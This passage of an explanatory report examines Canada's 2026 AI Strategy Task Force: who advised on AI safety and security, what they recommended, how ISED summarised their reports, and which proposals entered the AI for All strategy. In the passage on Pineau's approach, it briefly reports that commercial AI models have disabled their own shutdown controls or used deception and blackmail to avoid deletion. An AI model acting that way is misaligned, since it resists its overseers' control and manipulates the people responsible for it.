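### Solomon's defence and the public survey

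Solomon admitted that the list was imperfect and said the goal was "to be effective and to be open", BetaKit reported. He said people who were not on the list could take part through the public consultation. His spokesperson later claimed that the task force was diverse in sector as well as region. The claim about sectors has some basis, since some members came from outside companies and universities.

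Bergen, himself a member of the Task Force, called it "exactly the kind of collaborative process" his group had long wanted. Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, was a more independent supporter. He told the Canadian Press that a 30-day timeline was "almost unheard of", but he liked the urgency because the technology was moving fast and Canada was slow to adopt it. But he thought the membership leaned toward industry, and asked who would argue for education and for making sure every Canadian benefits.

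The public consultation, which ISED called the largest in the department's history, reached many people outside the panel. ISED reported that 15% of the respondents who gave their industry worked in arts, entertainment or recreation, a sector with no one on the Task Force. Global News listed environmental damage, job displacement and the loss of intellectual property among the main concerns. People without a representative on the panel could therefore at least get their concerns into the government's summary.

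Survey respondents had less influence than task force members over what happened next. Their answers reached the government mostly as themes sorted by AI, whereas Solomon said he had read the members' reports himself. An organization could send in a full set of proposals, as CUPE did, but it needed the staff to write them within a month. Scassa pointed out that short deadlines favour people with time and resources and are especially hard on civil society organizations and small businesses. The respondents were self-selected, and more than a third of those who named their industry worked in information technology or cybersecurity. Some groups boycotted the survey, and their own submissions reached ministers eight weeks after ISED had published its summary.

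## Which members worked on AI safety, and what did they advise?

Sam Ramadori was the only member who worked for an organization devoted to preventing dangerous behaviour by advanced AI systems, but ISED assigned him to security rather than safe AI. The four members who advised on safe AI and public trust wrote mainly about harm from AI products and about public confidence. The government later proposed a digital safety regulator much like the one Taylor Owen wanted, but it did not adopt the general bans on high-risk uses that two other members recommended.

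### Three meanings of safety

"AI safety" can mean at least three things. Many researchers use it for work to stop advanced systems from deceiving people, resisting shutdown or otherwise escaping human control. Others mean protecting people from AI products already on the market, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm. Governments and companies often have a third aim, to make the public confident enough to use AI. An advertising campaign might achieve that without making any product safer, and a strict law might protect people but slow adoption.

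The table places six members by their record and by what they wrote.

| Member | Theme | Relevant record | Main concern in the member report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramadori | Security | Runs LawZero | National security and sovereign technology |
| Bruce | Security | Former head of the Communications Security Establishment | Securing AI models and reporting incidents |
| Owen | Safe AI | Directs a McGill centre on technology and democracy; advised Ottawa on online harms | Harm from AI products and platforms |
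| Wells | Safe AI | Dean of engineering | Harm from AI products; government use of AI |
| Adeyemi | Safe AI | Law and business student | Discrimination and harm to children |
| Pineau | Safe AI | Chief AI officer at Cohere; former head of AI research at Meta | Public confidence and measurable harms |

### LawZero and Sam Ramadori

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to reduce dangers including algorithmic bias, deliberate misuse and loss of human control, according to McIntyre (2025) in *Yoshua Bengio launches research group to build safer AI agents*. LawZero grew out of Mila and still works from Mila's building in Montreal. It had about 40 staff by July 2026, according to Patriquin (2026) in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

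LawZero's main project is a system called Scientist AI. Commercial chatbots imitate human behaviour, which critics say companies do to keep people using them. LawZero is instead building its model on statements that are demonstrably true or false, so that it will predict and explain without trying to please or persuade. The model is also meant to have no goals of its own, including self-preservation. LawZero first aims to build a tool that other companies could attach to their models as a guardrail, and might later build a complete alternative to ChatGPT.

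Ramadori is a business executive rather than a safety researcher. Before becoming LawZero's co-president and executive director, he ran BrainBox AI, whose software manages buildings. He shares Bengio's fears about advanced AI. He told Patriquin that the safety situation is getting worse as models become smarter, and he raised the possibility of attacks on electricity grids and banks and of AI-assisted biological weapons.

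Journalists mostly reported recommendations from Ramadori's member report that were not about AI safety. BetaKit, which had a reporter read every submission, highlighted three. Ramadori wanted a coalition of "middle powers" to pool money, computing capacity and research as an alternative to dependence on the United States or China. He proposed that BOREALIS, a federal defence research bureau, house a Canadian version of In-Q-Tel, the fund that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. He also wanted BOREALIS to make a few large bets on Canadian companies in fields such as AI and quantum technology. Hemmadi adds that he called for a plan to protect energy and data infrastructure from military attack.

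None of these measures would directly test or restrain an advanced AI system. BetaKit listed only the ideas it found most compelling, so Ramadori may have written more about such systems. His theme probably also influenced his advice, because ISED asked the security members about cybersecurity and defence. But it also asked them about emerging risks from AI. That gave Ramadori at least as much room to discuss loss of control as the safe AI questions would have, since those focused on trust. Assigning him to security was therefore less odd than it looks from his employer's name.

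Like several other members, Ramadori recommended public spending of a kind that could help his own organization. He was seeking federal money for LawZero by July 2026. By October, Canada and Germany had backed it with $300 million, according to a BetaKit story linked in Riehl's (2026) *Federal government launches new national AI council*. This joint funding of safety research by two middle powers resembles the coalition he had proposed, although no available evidence connects the money to his report.

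### The reports on safe AI and security

Owen's advice was the most detailed on how the government could regulate AI. Owen (2026), in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, argued that Canada could start without a general AI law by reviving two bills that had failed in the previous Parliament. The first was the Online Harms Act, which he wanted to extend from social media to AI products such as chatbots. A new Digital Safety Commission would be able to demand data from companies, audit their algorithms and impose penalties. Companies would have to:

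- assess and reduce risks both before and after releasing a system
- give children extra protection, including crisis procedures in chatbots
- remove child sexual abuse material and intimate images that people had shared without consent.

Owen wanted the second bill, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, to require labels and watermarks on AI-generated content, disclosure of training data, and human review of automated decisions that seriously affect people.

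Owen argued that if technical fixes fail to make AI trustworthy, or fail to convince the public, trust has to come from institutions that can hold companies to account. He cited surveys in which 32% of Canadians thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks and 85% wanted government oversight. Those figures show that regulation would be popular, but not whether it would make people trust AI more. He came closest to the risks of advanced AI when he proposed a duty to reduce "systemic" risks, pointing to European rules on the most capable general-purpose models. He accepted that Canada might eventually need a separate AI law.

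Mary Wells went further in some respects, calling for "red lines" for uses of AI whose risks are too severe or too poorly understood, and a requirement that a human stay involved when AI agents do critical work. Both ideas could apply to advanced systems as well as ordinary products. She also proposed an independent regulator or commissioner to monitor the government's own use of AI. Her most specific proposal was to keep anyone under 18 from using AI companions that try to form an emotional bond or are designed to be addictive, according to the University of Waterloo's *Don't let kids use risky AI models, Dean Wells urges government* (2026). She also wanted chatbots to identify themselves, and people to be able to find out whether a company had trained a commercial system on their data and to withdraw permission.

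Doyin Adeyemi also recommended bans modelled on the European Union's AI Act. Her examples included real-time biometric surveillance and systems that judge guilt, according to Hemmadi. For children, she wanted rules like California's, under which chatbots must remind young users that they are talking to a machine and companies must have procedures for mental health emergencies.

Joelle Pineau was more concerned about losing public support. She told the government to "aggressively tackle the negative public sentiment" or face a backlash that would waste much of the country's investment. She preferred applying existing laws sector by sector, with a new federal unit to coordinate the work. She also proposed a shared classification of observable, measurable harms (a "taxonomy of risks") and guidelines for how companies should evaluate and report them.

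Pineau's approach would help regulators concentrate on harms they can prove. It could also give too little weight to dangers that have not yet happened, the ones that most concern LawZero. It could still take some account of them, because researchers can test for some warning signs. Patriquin, for example, mentions commercial models that have disabled their own shutdown controls or used deception and blackmail to avoid deletion.

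Shelly Bruce's security report made some of the firmest proposals for developers of large AI models. She wanted minimum security requirements for companies running large or widely used models, including cyber defences, independent assessments and a record of every component. Companies would also have to report serious incidents and near misses. She wanted the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the federal government launched in November 2024, to work on security as well as safety. She also wanted Canada to offer to host the next major international meeting on AI safety and security.

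Other members thought new rules would do harm. Ben Bergen argued that it was too late for Canada to influence the most advanced models and too early to regulate applications that did not yet exist. Dan Debow wanted the government to rely on existing law and, if it had to regulate, to have simple rules ready within six months.

### How ISED condensed the reports

That disagreement is hard to see in the Summary of Inputs. ISED reported that its language-model system put at least 90% of responses in the right category. Staff then used the system's output to draft the summary, copying some passages directly.

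A summary can be unfair even if the sorting is accurate. Owen's call for a regulator and Debow's warning against new rules could both be correctly sorted under "regulation", but a list of common themes would hide the conflict between them. According to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, ISED did not disclose its prompts or explain how it measured success, so readers also can't repeat the analysis.

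The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, tested ISED's summary by giving all 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asking for the main themes and disagreements. He found that ISED had softened the advice, most importantly on trust and safety. Nearly all the members agreed that adoption depends on trust, but the summary largely left out their disagreement over regulation.

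Geist's method also has a weakness, since a chatbot asked to find disagreements will tend to find some. But human readers came to similar conclusions. Hemmadi found the members split on regulation, and BetaKit's reporter described their suggestions as "sometimes conflicting". ISED fairly warned that its conclusions were summaries and did not give a detailed view of the consultation, but that does not justify writing of a "general consensus" without mentioning the dispute over new laws.

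Scassa criticized the same passage for a different reason. ISED said that certification, audits and AI literacy programs would support public trust. She argued that such tools amount mostly to self-regulation unless they have a legal framework around them, and she suspected that the government had been heading toward self-regulation from the start.

### Which proposals reached AI for All

ISED's digest did omit some specific proposals. Its passage on safe AI and trust covers audits, trust labels and tiered risk assessments, but not children, banned uses or a digital safety commission. However, Solomon said he had also read the reports themselves. The digest was also a poor guide to what the government did next.

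| Proposal | In ISED's digest of the member reports | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Digital safety regulator (Owen) | Not in the safe AI passage | Introduced a bill to create one |
| Bans on the riskiest uses (Wells, Adeyemi) | Only "tiered risk assessments" | No plan for a general AI law |
| Trust label for AI products (Blais) | "Trust labels" | Proposed a certification program |

Owen's proposal for a regulator fared best. In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, which would establish a Digital Safety Commission of Canada, according to Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026). The Task Force was not solely responsible, since the failed Online Harms Act had already included such a commission and Owen had advised the government on online harms before he joined the panel. News of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's exchanges with ChatGPT had also made AI safety a political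 issue, according to Osman's *AI strategy includes few measures to head off harms, critics warn* (2026).

The proposed bans fared worst. The government did not appear to be planning another general AI bill, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*. Critics writing in Unpublished's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* called the approach largely voluntary and complained that it set no legal requirements for any type of high-risk system. That also leaves little room for Bruce's compulsory security terms. Wells's narrower proposal on AI companions had a better chance because, Osman reported, the government was considering a ban on chatbots for children.

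The certification program resembles the trust label that Olivier Blais proposed, although he was advising on adoption rather than safety. Blakes' *Canada's AI for All Strategy* also lists watermarks on AI-generated content, which both Owen and Wells had wanted, and $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Part of that money is for technical research and evaluating models. Of these measures, the institute's expansion comes closest to addressing the dangers of advanced AI.

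Owen was disappointed by AI for All. He told Osman that it was, in its detail, "an AI adoption strategy", and contrasted its vague promises on protection with its precise spending plans for computing. Arvind Gupta, another member, thought public feeling about AI safety had changed since the panel began its work and that this partly explained why the strategy took so long.

### The safety panel and the National Council

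The government already had a panel on AI risk when Solomon named the Task Force. It had announced the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group in March 2025, with Bengio as chair. ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* lists ten members:

- Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal and Mila
- Jeff Clune, University of British Columbia
- David Duvenaud, University of Toronto
- Golnoosh Farnadi, McGill University
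- David Lie, University of Toronto
- Deval Pandya, Vector Institute
- Joelle Pineau, McGill University
- Deborah Raji, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights
- Elissa Strome, CIFAR
- Adam White, University of Alberta and Amii

Pineau was the only member of the group on the Task Force, and the list still gives her previous job at Meta. The group had expertise that the Task Force lacked. Duvenaud, for example, had led a team at the AI company Anthropic that tests whether models behave as intended, and Raji studies how to evaluate AI systems and hold their makers accountable.

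The best argument for having so few safety specialists on the Task Force is that this separate group advises the minister and the Canadian AI Safety Institute on new research and emerging risks. Its members meet every six to eight weeks, which suits a fast-moving technical subject better than a 30-day exercise. They also work under published conflict-of-interest rules. Adding several of them to the Task Force would have duplicated some of their work.

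But the Task Force advised on how fast to spread AI, which companies to support and what laws to pass, and all of those choices affect safety. The safety group could have advised on them too, since its mandate includes AI governance, but it does not appear to have published any advice on the strategy. In his message introducing ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Solomon credited the 28-member Task Force and did not name the safety group. The group's only member on the Task Force was an executive at a company that sells AI models. One or two of the group's independent researchers could have joined the Task Force without much duplication, and could have answered Bergen's claim that Canada was too late to influence advanced AI.

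Safety researchers had other ways to reach the minister. Solomon had appeared at public events with Bengio and said the government intended to work with LawZero. That access may have helped with research funding, but it did not replace published advice on the strategy, which others could read and dispute.

The government brought safety and economic advice together in October 2026, when Carney launched the National Council. Bengio is a member, as is Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. Neither had been on the Task Force. The other members named in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) are:

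- Ajay Agrawal, of the Creative Destruction Lab
- Sanja Fidler, who used to lead an Nvidia research lab
- John Graham, head of the pension investor CPP Investments
- Jordan Jacobs, co-founder of the investment firm Radical Ventures
- Eric Lamarre, an advisor at McKinsey
- Valérie Pisano, head of Mila
- Thomas Pitfield, a senator
- Jody Thomas, a former national security advisor
- Louis Vachon, former head of the National Bank of Canada
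- Michelle Zatlyn, co-founder of the internet company Cloudflare
- Patrick Pichette, who sits ex officio, meaning by virtue of his government job.

Agrawal and Pichette are the only council members who also served on the Task Force, where both advised on scaling companies and attracting investment. None of the four Task Force members who had worked on safe AI and public trust joined the council. Its mandate includes making AI safer, speeding up adoption and supporting Canadian companies, so Bengio and Hadfield can now raise safety concerns directly with investment specialists. But they joined four months after the strategy's launch, so they can influence only how the government carries it out and revises it.
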